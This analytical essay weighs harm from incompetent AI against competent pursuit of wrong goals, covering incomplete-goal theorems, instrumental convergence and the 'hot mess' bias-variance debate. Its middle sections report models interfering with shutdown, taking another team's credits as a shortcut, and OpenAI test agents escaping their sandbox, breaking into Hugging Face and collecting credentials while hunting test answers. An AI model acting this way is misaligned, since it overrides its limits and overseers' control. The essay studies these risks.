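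They are also uncertain, because Claude itself classified the actions and Anthropic could see little of its customers' wider systems. Anthropic often could not tell whether an action was real or part of a test, or whether a person checked the result later. A customer can see more of its own systems but may know much less about the model. In the PocketOS case, the model's developer, the maker of the coding tool, the hosting company and the customer each controlled a different part of the setup.

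Defenders can fairly say that operators can cure this ignorance by listing an agent's permissions and removing the ones it does not need. The agent will not secretly regain them unless it looks for them. But the PocketOS agent did look, probably only to finish its task. For agents like this, the line between delegated power and power a system gains for itself is less clear than it must be for Carlsmith's argument to work.

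### Many copies failing together

Even if one copy of a system can do only limited harm, all the copies together may be able to do far more. Scharre made this point about autonomous weapons, and it also applies to Cruise, whose cars all carried the same fault. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay is generally optimistic about accidents, but it says that an AI agent in control of almost every consumer device could cause a catastrophic loss of data.

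Suppose an agent runs on a billion phones and can erase the files on each. A fault that appears at random on one phone in a million would destroy a thousand people's files. A faulty update that reaches every phone at once could destroy a billion people's files, even though each copy of the agent controls only one phone. An operator who estimated the possible harm from what one copy controls would underestimate it by a factor of a billion.

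The essay proposes preventing such concentration, which it considers a bigger problem than the accidents themselves. Companies can also send an update to a few devices first, or keep backups that the agent cannot reach. These measures are practical, and a merely faulty agent would not deliberately try to defeat them. But a company that wants every customer to use its agent has little reason to limit its own market share.

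### Three meanings of "worse"

Part of the disagreement comes from the word "worse". Someone who calls a wrong goal worse than incompetence may be comparing the worst possible outcomes, the expected total harm, or the difficulty of correcting the failure.

A capable system with a wrong goal can do at least as much harm as an incompetent one with the same access, because it could cause on purpose anything the incompetent one could cause by accident. It might also gain further access. The difference in worst-case harm is large for a system that drives a car but small for one that could start a nuclear war.

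Expected total harm is the sum of each possible loss multiplied by its probability. Accidents can add a lot to this total because they happen often. *The Mechanisms of AI Harm* (Hoffmann, 2025) reports that incidents of harm from AI have surged as more people use it. A count of incidents is only a rough guide, since it includes deliberate misuse and can rise because people report more.

Suppose that AI accidents kill 1,000 people every year, and that there is also some yearly chance of a capable AI with a wrong goal killing 100 million. If that chance is 1 in 100,000, the two dangers are equal in expectation:

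100,000,000 × 1/100,000 = 1,000 deaths a year

In expectation, the wrong goal is ten times worse than the accidents if the chance is 1 in 10,000, but the accidents are ten times worse if it is 1 in a million. People can count accidents, but they can't measure such a small chance by waiting to see how often the event happens, so the ranking depends on a probability that researchers dispute.

They dispute it by far more than a factor of ten. In 2021 Carlsmith put the chance of an existential catastrophe from power-seeking AI by 2070 at about 5%, a figure he called subjective and highly unstable, and in May 2022 he raised it to more than 10%. Spread evenly over 49 years, 5% is about 1 in 1,000 a year, a hundred times the break-even chance in the example. The comparison is loose because he was estimating the chance of permanent disempowerment, which might not involve mass death.

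The Knight First Amendment Institute essay calls catastrophic misalignment a "speculative" risk, meaning that nobody yet knows whether the true risk is zero. It compares this risk to that of an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave about a 2% chance of hitting the Earth. Further measurements resolved the uncertainty about the asteroid, and research might do the same for misalignment.

Until it does, even a strong sceptic may have trouble ignoring the risk. Someone who thinks there is a 99% chance that the true risk is zero, and a 1% chance that Carlsmith's original 5% is right, would put the risk at about 0.05% by 2070. That is almost exactly the break-even chance of 1 in 100,000 a year. Deaths from accidents could also rise from 1,000 a year to 32,000 after five years if the number of AI systems in use doubled every year and each stayed as dangerous as before. And a mistake in a nuclear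 warning system could cause a rare catastrophe, so incompetence as well as wrong goals can carry a small chance of enormous harm.

The accidents support the reply more clearly when it comes to how hard faults are to correct, even though some took months to fix. Carlsmith also warned that strategic systems might behave well in tests so that people would deploy them, but an incompetent system has no such motive. Nothing in the Therac-25 was working to hide its fault when Fritz Hager set out to reproduce it.

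## Whether harm from competent pursuit of a wrong goal is unbounded

An incompetent system can destroy only what people have put within its reach. The case for fearing wrong goals more than incompetence depends on whether competent pursuit of a wrong goal has a similar limit. Langosco and colleagues wrote that a capable agent with a wrong goal can reach "arbitrarily bad states", citing *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021). That paper's mathematical result holds only under a condition that the quoted phrase omits. It also assumes that the system can already bring about any possible state of the world, so a separate argument is needed to show how a system would get that much power.

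### A model of an incomplete goal

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell start from the fact that people cannot write down everything they care about. In their model, a human can change the world only through a robot, and the robot's goal leaves something out. The model has four parts:

- The *attributes* are the L features of the world that the human cares about. The human's utility, U, rises whenever any attribute rises.
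- The *resource constraint*, C(s) ≤ 0, determines which states s of the world are possible. C also rises with every attribute, so once resources run out, the robot can raise one attribute only by lowering another.
- The *proxy goal* is what the robot pursues. It rises with each of J attributes, where J is less than L, and ignores the others.
- The *floor* of an attribute, written b, is the lowest value it can take.

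The robot keeps improving its proxy score and eventually gets as close as it can to the highest possible score.

The paper's example is a system that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, but they put only revenue and engagement quality into the goal. Utility is the sum of the four attributes, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Total utility rises at first, then levels off and falls below its starting point, so a short trial would have made the system look successful.

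The loss in this example is limited, though. If the goal weighs revenue and engagement equally, the system ends with about 7.1 of each and none of the other two attributes, for a total of about 14 out of a possible 20. Pushing the neglected attributes below zero would not help the system, because their squares would be positive and so use up resources.

### The two theorems

By Theorem 1, if the world settles into a final state, every neglected attribute ends at its floor. If one ended above its floor, the robot could lower it slightly and use the freed resources to raise an attribute in its goal. That would improve its score, so the robot would not have finished. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell point out that the final state need not be bad. If the floors are at comfortable levels, people may lose little.

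Theorem 2 is about how bad the outcome can get. Choose any level of utility u, however low, and any attribute that the goal neglects. Under one condition, there is a threshold B such that if the attribute's floor is below B, full pursuit of the proxy must bring utility down to u or lower. The condition is that for every u, the set

{s : C(s) ≤ 0 and U(s) ≥ u}

is compact, which here means closed and limited in extent. Loosely, if the robot pushes the world far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or worse than u.

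The proof uses the same kind of trade as Theorem 1. Call a possible state acceptable if its utility is at least u. The set of acceptable states is compact, so one of them has the highest proxy score. If the floor is low enough, the robot can improve on that score by lowering the neglected attribute and raising one in its goal. The new state scores higher than any acceptable state, so it must be unacceptable. A robot that keeps improving its score must therefore eventually leave the acceptable states. This condition on the floor is also necessary. For cases where it fails, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell construct a proxy that the robot can pursue to the limit while utility keeps returning to an acceptable level.

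According to the theorem, utility can fall below any given level if the floors are low enough. In a single world the floors are fixed, and utility can never drop below its value when every attribute is at its floor, so the theorem does not describe any one world in which harm has no limit. In the terms used for accidents, the floors determine exposure. The paper's introduction omits the condition about floors in the claim that optimizing any incomplete proxy eventually leaves the human "arbitrarily worse off", and the remark by Langosco and colleagues omits it too.

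### Four goods and 20 units

A small example, not taken from the paper, shows how much the harm depends on the floors. Four goods share 20 units of a resource, and utility is the sum of the natural logarithms of the four amounts. Each extra unit of a good therefore adds less utility than the one before, and utility falls without limit as any good approaches zero. The proxy counts two of the goods equally and ignores the other two.

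At 5 units each, utility is 4 ln 5, or 6.44, the highest total possible. The system then pushes both neglected goods down to a floor f and divides the rest between the counted goods, which get 10 − f each. Utility becomes

U = 2 ln(10 − f) + 2 ln f

| Each neglected good | Each counted good | Utility |
|---|---|---|
| 5 (start) | 5 | 6.44 |
| 1 | 9 | 4.39 |
| 0.1 | 9.9 | −0.02 |
| 0.01 | 9.99 | −4.61 |

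When the floor is already low, each further tenfold cut lowers utility by about another 4.6, so the loss grows without limit as the floor approaches zero. The counted goods cannot make up for this loss, because even a rise from 5 to nearly 10 units each adds less than 1.4 to utility.

The theorem requires a utility for every real value of an attribute, including negative ones, but the example uses logarithms, which exist only for positive amounts. The theorem's floors can fall towards minus infinity, while the example's floors approach zero. Measuring each good by its logarithm, y = ln x, removes these differences. Utility is then the sum of the four y values, the constraint is that the four values of eʸ add up to at most 20, and the floors become 0, −2.30 and −4.61. The example also lowers two floors together, although the theorem requires only one to be low enough. With one floor at 1 and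 the other at 0.01, utility is about −0.10.

The choice of logarithms matters as much as the floors. If utility were the sum of the square roots of the amounts, it would start at 8.94 and could not fall below 6.32 even with floors of zero. Whether a wrong goal could do unlimited harm therefore depends partly on whether losing the last of something is infinitely bad. People seldom seem to think it is, since they accept a small risk of death to cross the road for a coffee, but a finite loss could still include everything they care about.

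### When people can intervene

The guarantee of loss also assumes that the human sets the goal once and never intervenes. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell show that the guarantee no longer holds if the human can switch the robot off. It also no longer holds if the robot has to leave the neglected attributes unchanged, because the robot can then improve its score only by making the human better off. They acknowledge that leaving those attributes unchanged would be hard in practice, since the robot would have to avoid disturbing a large and unknown set of things.

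In another version, the human can replace the robot's goal at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, the human can guarantee against loss only by switching it off immediately. If it wastes nothing, the human can keep gaining by always setting its goal to the attributes that matter most at that moment. This works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for people to react and does not stop them from changing its goal.

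In the model, therefore, exposure and the time it takes to stop the system limit the harm from a wrong goal, just as they limit the harm from faults like Knight Capital's in the accident record. A wrong goal is a special danger only if the system can change those limits itself.

### The argument that capable agents will seek power

Money, computing power and access to other systems are useful for almost any goal, and so is staying switched on. A capable agent with a wrong goal might therefore acquire these resources even though nobody told it to seek power. Researchers call this instrumental convergence, because agents with different final goals would converge on the same means. Instrumental convergence is needed to get from Carlsmith's point about delegated power to the claim that a misdirected system could gain more power than it was given.

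Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, sets out Carlsmith's full argument, which concerns the period up to 2070:

1. People will be able to build powerful AI agents at a reasonable cost.
2. They will have strong incentives to do so.
3. Agents with the right goals will be much harder to build than agents with wrong goals that still look attractive to use.
4. Some of the agents with wrong goals will seek power over people in ways that have a large impact.
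5. This will grow until humanity has lost control entirely.
6. That loss will be an existential catastrophe.

Thorstad also examines a theorem by Alexander Turner and colleagues (2021), which holds that an agent does best by keeping its options open under most possible reward functions, in a certain mathematical sense of "most". For example, suppose an agent can either accept being switched off, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose among three others. If each of the four outcomes is equally likely to be the one its goal ranks highest, the agent does best by staying on in three cases out of four. But developers do not choose goals at random, and they can train a system to accept being switched off.

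Thorstad argues that people often confuse three claims: that power would help many agents achieve their goals, that many agents will pursue power, and that they will pursue it so far that their success would permanently disempower humanity. The argument for catastrophe needs the third claim, which is much stronger than the other two. Thorstad writes that he could use more money but would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, other people's welfare and the rule of law. An agent with several goals might likewise refuse to sacrifice its other goals for power.

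A defender can answer that the analogy assumes what is in dispute, since a system with wrong goals might not have those other values. Thorstad replies that language models understand human morality well. He asked GPT-4o, an older OpenAI model, to imagine being a superintelligent computer whose only aim was to cure cancer quickly, then asked whether it would give everyone tumours to speed up its research. It said it would not and gave sensible reasons. But a model's account of what it would do is weak evidence of how it will act when it has tools and a difficult task.

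Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, finds some truth in instrumental convergence but thinks it may not predict much, because we often cannot tell which option gives an agent more power without knowing what the agent wants. For example, one agent may value a laboratory more than a fortune, while another may have no use for the laboratory.

### Modest goals and small worlds

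In the experiments that made goal misgeneralization famous, a wrong goal can do little harm because the agent is confined. The CoinRun agent cannot leave its level, so the worst it can do is miss a coin. Its apparent goal is to reach the end of the level, after which it has nothing more to gain. The theorems do not cover such a goal because they assume that the robot can always do better by getting more of something.

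Langosco and colleagues also built a game in which an agent did gather more of a resource than it could use. The agent earned a reward for each chest it opened, which used up one key. In training there were twice as many chests as keys, so every key was useful. When the researchers instead provided twice as many keys as chests, the agent usually collected all the keys before opening the remaining chests, although the spare keys had no use. This resembles the hoarding that some researchers fear, but collecting the extra keys only delayed the agent's rewards.

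Many goals are also short-term. A system that only has to finish a task today gains nothing from power that would take a year to acquire. An agent also needs skill and opportunity to gain power, since it cannot use a security flaw it cannot find or an account it cannot reach.

These are good reasons to doubt that every misdirected system is dangerous, but they are less reassuring about a skilled agent that has tools and cannot finish its task by permitted means. Even a small, short-term goal might give such an agent a reason to look for more access.

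### What tests have found since 2023

For a long time, researchers had almost no evidence that real systems competently pursued wrong goals. Hadshar (2023), in *A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI*, found goal misgeneralization only in demonstrations, and found no real-world harm from it. She also found no convincing case of a deployed system seeking power. The systems of the time may not have been capable or goal-directed enough for either to occur.

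The evidence was stronger for *specification gaming*, in which a system does what its designers literally asked for instead of what they meant. For example, a healthcare program trained to predict spending rated Black patients as less sick than they were because hospitals had spent less on their care. The wrong goal caused harm, but the program did not extend its own reach.

In 2025 Palisade Research reported that some language models interfered with attempts to shut them down during a simple task. According to *The Logic of Machine Self-Preservation* (2026), the rate differed between companies' models and was highest for xAI's Grok 4. This suggests that training affects the behaviour and that it is not inevitable in language models. Instructions reduced the behaviour but did not end it. Follow-up work found that ambiguous instructions explained much of it. A model that misunderstands whether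 it should finish a task or allow a shutdown is not necessarily trying to preserve itself.

In *Instrumental Choices*, Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko (2026) tried to remove that ambiguity. They gave ten models seven realistic computing tasks, such as keeping a service running within its budget. Each task had an official procedure and a shortcut, such as taking another team's credits or disabling a shutdown control. Each model did each task three times under each of eight sets of conditions, for 1,680 runs in total.

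The models took the shortcut in 86 runs, or 5.1%. The reported differences between conditions imply that the instructions allowed it in about 18 of these runs. Two Gemini models accounted for two-thirds of the 86, while Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.5 never took the shortcut.

Blocking the official route had the largest effect, raising the number of shortcuts from 4 in 210 runs to 37 in 210. Telling the models that success was critical made no difference. When the instructions allowed the shortcut but it no longer helped with the task, models almost stopped using it. This supports the idea that they took it because it was useful.

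Models also responded differently to the same obstacle. When safe savings could not cover a budget shortfall, GLM-5.1 took credits from another team and wrote that the finance department would sort it out later. GPT-5.5 reported the shortfall and left the task unfinished. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues found no evidence that any model was coherently planning against its users. Their tasks were short and took place in closed environments, so shortcuts could not do any real harm.

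### The Hugging Face breach of July 2026

Two months later, agents did gain access to systems outside a test. OpenAI was measuring how well its models could exploit flaws in software, with fewer safeguards than its public products have. The agents were supposed to work alone and offline, but they got internet access, shared information with each other and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of this to an unreleased research model.

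The agents were looking for answers to the test. It had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed with each other during the breach. Finding test answers is a modest, short-term goal, but the agents rarely gave up. They gained administrator-level control of several groups of Hugging Face's computers and later of an OpenAI research cluster.

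Most of the agents already had the right answer but mistakenly believed that the grader would reject it unless they had found it by the intended method. OpenAI's version of the grader did not check the method, so the extra effort could not improve their scores. This mistake made them pursue a wrong goal for longer, and their skill made the result serious.

Some agents stopped working on their own tasks and began collecting access and credentials that might help the whole group. This is the clearest real-world example so far of what instrumental convergence predicts. But other agents refused to join in, and a few acted to stop the transfer of private data. One agent paused because it recognised that its next step was unauthorised, then went ahead when another agent told it to. These models had the moral understanding that Thorstad describes, but it did not reliably control what they did.

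OpenAI blames the agents' cheating partly on training that had rewarded similar behaviour. The cheating is therefore closer to specification gaming than to goal misgeneralization, in which the reward is correct but the system learns a different goal. The unauthorised communication is a better candidate for misgeneralization, because OpenAI believes it came from training in which agents were allowed to work together. The incident therefore only partly fills the gap that Hadshar found, though it does show what competent pursuit of a wrong goal can lead to.

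OpenAI took a long time to stop the agents. They began leaving messages for each other on 12 May, and an OpenAI team noticed some of this activity in late May but did not alert the people who later needed to know. In early July the agents overloaded an internal service, and OpenAI rebuilt it and removed their access. The agents regained internet access by 8 July, around the time the rebuild finished. The break-in at Hugging Face began a few days later, and OpenAI started stopping the test runs only on 19 July, after a security alert. OpenAI's account does not describe any agent resisting the shutdown.

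The agents did much less damage than their access allowed. They obtained a limited amount of private data, and OpenAI's customer data was not affected. Booth (2026) wrote in *How OpenAI Lost Control of an AI Model* that observers considered the incident the first real case of losing control of an AI system, and that similar behaviour in a hospital or power grid could have been much worse. OpenAI's product safeguards might have prevented the incident. In a later test, the company found that the ChatGPT setup could make models more than 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure.

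Other incidents suggest that this one was not unique. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI had disclosed a day earlier that it had paused a different unreleased model after it left its test environment and posted on the software site GitHub. According to thezvi's *Further Developments About Internal AI Models Hacking Things*, Anthropic then checked its own cybersecurity tests and found similar events, though its model did not have to break out because a miscommunication had left the internet connection open. In September, YAC News' *OpenAI's Agents Went Rogue and Broke Into Government Systems Across Three Continents* (2026) reported that Australia was investigating how an OpenAI agent had read non-public files on an internal government server and written other files to it.

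### How far a system's reach can grow

The harm in these incidents was bounded, because the agents could go only where flaws in real systems let them. But OpenAI had not chosen that limit and did not know where it was. Knight Capital's staff did not know their limit either, but if they had disconnected the faulty program from the market, it would not have looked for another way to trade. The OpenAI agents, by contrast, found another way onto the internet after engineers had removed the first.

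The arithmetic of cascades applies here too, with R as the average number of further systems an agent can get into from each one it enters. Repairs lower R, but an agent that can find new flaws may raise it back above 1, and its reach can then keep growing. Nobody has measured R for agents like these, and it must depend heavily on how well the surrounding systems are protected.

Access to computers is also much less than power over humanity. OpenAI's account describes no agent seeking more than computers, data and answers, so it does not establish the strong claim that Thorstad says the argument for catastrophe needs. It may also be weak evidence against that claim, because Tarsney concludes that instrumental convergence is more predictive for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or nearly absolute power, and agents stuck on a test had no such chance.

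## Whether more capable systems fail incoherently or by pursuing wrong goals

The OpenAI agents that broke into Hugging Face's systems were both skilled and mistaken, so neither incompetence nor a wrong goal fully explains what they did. If advanced systems nearly always failed in one of these ways, comparing them would matter much less. Some alignment researchers expect incompetence to fade as systems improve, which would leave wrong goals as the main danger. Others expect capable systems to keep failing erratically, in ways that serve no goal.

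### The expectation that incompetence will fade

The reasoning behind the first view is that training reduces errors and a more skilled system can handle more new situations. But the *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that advances in capability could also let AI systems pursue misaligned goals more effectively.

Some evidence supports the idea that capability failures fade. The research organisation METR measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task (in human working time) that the model completes at a given success rate. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the 50% and 80% horizons have followed very similar trends, so METR expects the same at higher success rates. It has not measured the 99% horizon, which would require many more tasks, all very short.

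Even if METR is right, people may not see fewer failures, because they give better systems longer tasks. An agent with a 1% chance of failing in each hour has about a 10% chance of failing during a 10-hour task. If the agent's hourly chance of failing halves but its owner gives it 20-hour tasks, its chance of failing during each task is still about 10%.

### Sohl-Dickstein's hypothesis

In 2023 the AI researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein questioned the assumption that a superintelligent system would pursue one well-defined goal far more consistently than any person or institution. He wrote that humans are apparently the smartest creatures on the planet, yet their goals conflict and change, and they often sabotage themselves. He proposed the "hot mess theory of intelligence", which holds that more intelligent agents tend to behave less coherently.

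He tested the idea with a small survey. Volunteers listed 60 AI models, animals, well-known people and organisations. Five people ranked the whole list by intelligence, and six others ranked it by how well each entity's behaviour fitted a single consistent set of goals. He did not tell them his hypothesis. Among living creatures, organisations and AI models alike, those ranked as more intelligent tended to be ranked as less coherent.

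Sohl-Dickstein called this a pilot experiment. The raters largely agreed about intelligence but disagreed widely about coherence, so they may have understood the coherence question differently. He also pointed out that people might call a clever animal incoherent only because they cannot follow its plans.

Another of his caveats matters more for the danger from wrong goals. He suggested that an agent's effectiveness is roughly its total capability multiplied by the fraction it applies coherently. If capability rises tenfold while that fraction falls from 80% to 40%, the agent becomes five times as effective. A commenter on *notes on the hot mess theory of ai misalignment* made the same point with the example of humans, who sabotage themselves but still control the fate of gorillas.

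Sohl-Dickstein also thought incoherence was less likely to take people by surprise, because it would be obvious at every stage of development. The claim that AI incompetence limits itself includes a similar idea, that failures are noticeable, and accidents such as the Therac-25 overdoses are evidence against it.

### Splitting error into bias and variance

Sohl-Dickstein later helped to test the idea on AI models directly. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, gave models the same task many times and split their errors into two parts:

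error = bias² + variance

*Bias* is the distance between a model's average answer and the right one. *Variance* is how widely the model's answers scatter around their average. *Error-incoherence* is the share of a model's error that changes from one attempt to the next, calculated as variance divided by error. For a set of questions, it is the total variance divided by the total error.

Suppose the right answer is 100 and two programs each try five times:

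| Answers | Bias² | Variance | Error-incoherence |
|---|---|---|---|
| 108, 109, 110, 111, 112 | 100 | 2 | 2% |
| 85, 90, 100, 110, 115 | 0 | 130 | 100% |

The programs have similar total errors, but the first makes the same error every time, while the second's errors vary. Hägele and colleagues associate high bias with consistently pursuing a wrong goal, and high variance with the "hot mess". For multiple-choice questions, they used a version of the formula that compares probabilities instead of numbers.

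The study tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family, all released in 2025. The tasks included science and general knowledge questions, repairs to real software, and questions about AI safety, such as how a model would respond to being disconnected. Each model attempted each question at least 30 times.

### Longer reasoning and larger models

Across all the tasks, error-incoherence rose as the models reasoned for longer or took more actions. Harder questions usually take longer, which might explain the pattern, so the researchers also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts with more reasoning than the median for that question had much higher error-incoherence than shorter ones, although accuracy was similar. A larger reasoning budget slightly reduced error-incoherence for all models but Sonnet 4.

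The results for model size were mixed. As Qwen3 models grew, their error-incoherence fell on easy questions and rose, though noisily, on the hardest. It also rose with size in Google's Gemma 3 family on the hardest general knowledge questions, but not in Meta's Llama 3.

In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small models to imitate an optimizer, a program that moves step by step towards the lowest point of a mathematical surface. Larger models came closer to the lowest point, and their bias fell much faster than their variance. The researchers concluded that the models learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it reliably over many steps.

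In a test with o4-mini, averaging several attempts also helped, reducing variance in proportion to the number of attempts without changing bias. But averaging is often unavailable for irreversible actions, such as deleting a database.

From these results, Hägele and colleagues predicted that future AI failures may look more like industrial accidents than consistent pursuit of goals nobody trained for. They gave the example of an AI that intends to run a nuclear power plant but gets distracted by French poetry, and the plant melts down. They made an exception for goals that developers train into a system by mistake, and thought such goals deserved relatively more research. The cheating behind the Hugging Face breach partly fits this exception.

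### What the critics said and what the authors changed

In *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case*, RobertM objected that the paper's measure of incoherence has little to do with the ordinary sense of the word. A broken model that always gives the same answer has no variance, so it counts as perfectly coherent. A model with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 counts as almost completely incoherent, though it hardly ever goes wrong. RobertM saw no reason to think such a model couldn't pursue a harmful goal.

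RobertM also argued that bias can come from inability. In the optimizer experiment, the smaller models strayed because they could not follow the path, rather than because they were pursuing a different goal. The fall in bias therefore shows that larger models were more skilled, but provides little evidence about which goals a far more capable system would learn. This objection is strong and applies well beyond that experiment. A capability failure can be consistent, as when the 737 MAX's software repeatedly pushed the nose down, so measuring bias cannot replace the tests that distinguish the two kinds of failure.

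One of the paper's authors replied that low bias and high variance would still be much better. Any unwanted goal would then vary between copies of the model and over time, so the copies would be less likely to work towards the same bad end. The author also said the measure shows how errors divide into bias and variance, not how many there are. Companies work hard to reduce errors but make no special effort to change that division.

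The two sides also disagreed about schemers, models that would deliberately behave well until they had a chance to misbehave. RobertM said the paper ruled them out by assumption. The author answered that a schemer would count as biased because it would consistently bring about an outcome nobody wanted. That follows from the definition, but a test couldn't measure that outcome if the schemer behaved well throughout.

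A commenter who defended the research gave a better reason to take variance seriously. A system with strong skills and one wrong goal should fail the same way each time, as the CoinRun agent did when it kept running right. Scattered failures are some evidence that a system doesn't have both. The commenter still thought "extremely weak" would be a well-calibrated description of that evidence.

*another short critique of the anthropic hot mess paper* questioned the result about longer reasoning. On many questions, a short argument can make only one or two answers look plausible, while a long one can make a case for several. The answers from longer attempts would then vary more because of the questions, whatever model was answering. Comparing longer and shorter attempts at the same question does not rule this out.

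The authors accepted some of the criticism. One agreed that the word "coherence" had caused confusion and that "cross-sample error-consistency" would be more precise. They also agreed that some of their writing had overstated what the results meant for alignment, especially of superintelligent systems. An earlier abstract of *The Hot Mess of AI* said that models become more incoherent as they reason for longer. The revised abstract says that the models' failures become more incoherent. The revised blog post calls the link between intelligence and error-incoherence "inconsistent". The authors kept their forecast of industrial accidents.

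### Measuring the same answers again

The most damaging criticism came in October 2026. Graham, Barsheshat and colleagues (2026), in *An Investigation of Model Coherence*, reanalysed the paper's own data. For multiple-choice questions on which each attempt gives a single letter, they showed that error-incoherence on one question is approximately

(1 − p_m) / (1 − p_g)

where p_m is the share of attempts that give the model's most common answer and p_g is the share that give the correct one. If the most common answer is correct, the two shares are equal and the result is about 1, however rarely the model errs. A model that is right eight times out of nine therefore scores about 100%, while one that gives the same wrong answer eight times out of nine and is right once scores 12.5%.

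As a result, error-incoherence can rise while a model becomes more consistent. Suppose a weak model always gives the same wrong answer to each of 50 questions and answers another 50 correctly 80% of the time. It departs from its usual answer in 10% of all attempts and is wrong in 60%, so its error-incoherence is about 17%. A stronger model is consistently wrong on only 10 questions and answers the other 90 correctly 95% of the time. It departs from its usual answer in only 4.5% of attempts and is wrong in 14.5%, but its error-incoherence is about 31%.

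Graham and colleagues tried four other measures on the hardest general knowledge questions, including how often two attempts disagree. By all four, the largest Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 models were more consistent than the smallest. *The Hot Mess of AI* can still be defended on the grounds that it set out to measure the make-up of errors, and that variance does form a larger share of the error that remains. But this gives little support to the idea that larger models behave more erratically.

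Variation between answers need not mean confusion either, since a question may be ambiguous or a model may have no preference. In one earlier experiment, researchers made models choose which country's citizens to save, and the answers varied. When other researchers added a neutral option, GPT-4o chose it every time.

Graham and colleagues wrote 175 clear questions with high stakes or obvious answers, such as whether it is safe to drive after four beers. They asked each model every question 20 times, and another AI model sorted the answers into incompatible positions. Sixteen models from OpenAI and Anthropic, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 5 and Fable 5, averaged only about 1.06 positions per question. They designed the method to catch only glaring contradictions. They also tested only single questions without tools, so the results don't show whether the same models stay consistent during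 long tasks.

Models that researchers had deliberately made misaligned were much less consistent. A version of GPT-4.1 trained to write insecure code gave five incompatible accounts of who it was. Researchers often study such models as stand-ins for AI systems with wrong goals, but if the models contradict themselves this badly, experiments on them may reveal little about how a coherent misaligned system would behave.

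### How reliable newer agents are

Tests of agents are more relevant to the forecast of industrial accidents, because agents take many steps and can change things as they go. Rabanser and colleagues ran each task five times on models up to GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, and found that reliability had risen much less than accuracy. They scored an agent's consistency on each task as (2p − 1)², where p is its success rate on that task. An agent that always succeeds or always fails scores 1, and one that succeeds in four runs out of five scores 0.36.

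Consistency was low for all 15 models, and smaller models were often as consistent as larger ones or more so. Rabanser and colleagues suggest that larger models' runs differ more because these models have more ways to approach a task. Although inconsistency persisted, other aspects of reliability improved. The confidence that newer models expressed matched their results more closely, and the newest models broke rules less often.

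Variation also matters more in some parts of a task than in others. Yagubyan (2026), in *How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, found that agents usually chose the same tools in the same order but varied the details they entered. Runs with a consistent sequence of tools were correct 90% of the time, compared with 61% for inconsistent ones. Variation in the details had no clear effect on success, but one wrong detail in a customer database could send a refund to the wrong person.

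More recent models are still inconsistent. *ChiProgramBench* (2026) asked agents to reconstruct electronic circuits by experimenting on their pins. Claude Opus 5.5 passed both attempts on a third of the 18 tasks, and GPT-6 Astra did so on 28% to 39%, depending on how much help it had. These figures are low partly because the tasks were hard, and an agent that fails every time is still consistent. But scores on the two attempts differed by 7 to 16 percentage points on average, so chance still affected how well the agents did.

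### Errors that repeat

Other tests found systematic errors. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) gave three small models about 100,000 versions of each of several school mathematics problems, changing only the names and numbers. In one problem, 82% of the failures by OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b occurred when a particular fraction was 2/7, and the model repeatedly got the multiplication wrong. A majority vote among many attempts removed the random errors but not the repeated ones.

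*The Hot Mess of AI* would count an error like this as mostly bias, because the model makes it every time. But the consistency comes from a missing skill, not from a goal of miscalculating two-sevenths.

*VLMs Trace Without Tracking* (2026) found a similar pattern when models had to follow tangled paths in images. When two runs of the same model both failed on an image, they gave the same wrong sequence of colours 42% to 74% of the time, depending on the model. Chance is very unlikely to explain this, because there were so many possible sequences. Incompetence can therefore be consistent or erratic, and the dispute over how models fail is partly about these two kinds of incompetence.

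### How random and consistent errors add up

Consistency matters because errors in the same direction add up much faster than random ones. Suppose a system makes 10,000 independent errors, each of size 1 and equally likely to be too high or too low. Most of them cancel out, and the size of their sum is typically about 100, the square root of 10,000. If all the errors had the same sign, the sum would be 10,000, or 100 times as large.

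The best mathematical reason to fear a wrong goal more than confusion is that a confused system's actions partly cancel out, while a system with a wrong goal keeps pushing in one direction. The gap widens over time because accumulated random errors grow with the square root of the number of actions, while consistent errors grow in proportion to that number.

But the same arithmetic makes high error-incoherence less reassuring, because a system that looks almost perfectly incoherent on a single action can still end up far off in one direction after many, unless somebody corrects it along the way. Suppose each error is +1 with probability 50.5% and −1 with probability 49.5%, so the average is 0.01. Bias squared is then 0.0001, variance is 0.9999, and error-incoherence is 99.99%. After 10,000 actions, the consistent drift is 100, about the same as the typical random error. After a million actions,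 the drift is 10,000 and the typical random error is only 1,000.

### Why harms do not cancel

Errors cancel only when one can make up for another. A trading program that buys too many shares in the morning and too few in the afternoon may end the day with roughly the right number. A radiotherapy machine that gives one patient twice the correct dose and the next patient none gives the correct dose on average, but it harms both patients. If each of 10,000 errors kills one person, 10,000 people die, whether or not the errors are related.

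A few failures can also do more harm than all the rest combined. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) notes that most failures of AI agents are harmless but some are catastrophic. If 9,999 failures cost $100 each and one costs $50 million, the single failure accounts for about 98% of the total loss. An operator who had seen only the $100 failures would badly underestimate the danger.

Errors must also be independent to cancel, and copies of one model share its defects, just as Cruise's cars did. Even a weak connection between errors makes a large difference. If n errors of size 1 are equally likely to be positive or negative, and every pair has a correlation of ρ, the typical size of their sum is

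√(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

If 10,000 errors each have a standard deviation of 1, their sum has a standard deviation of 100 when the correlation between each pair, ρ, is zero. When ρ is 0.01, the standard deviation of the sum is about 1,005, or about ten times as large.

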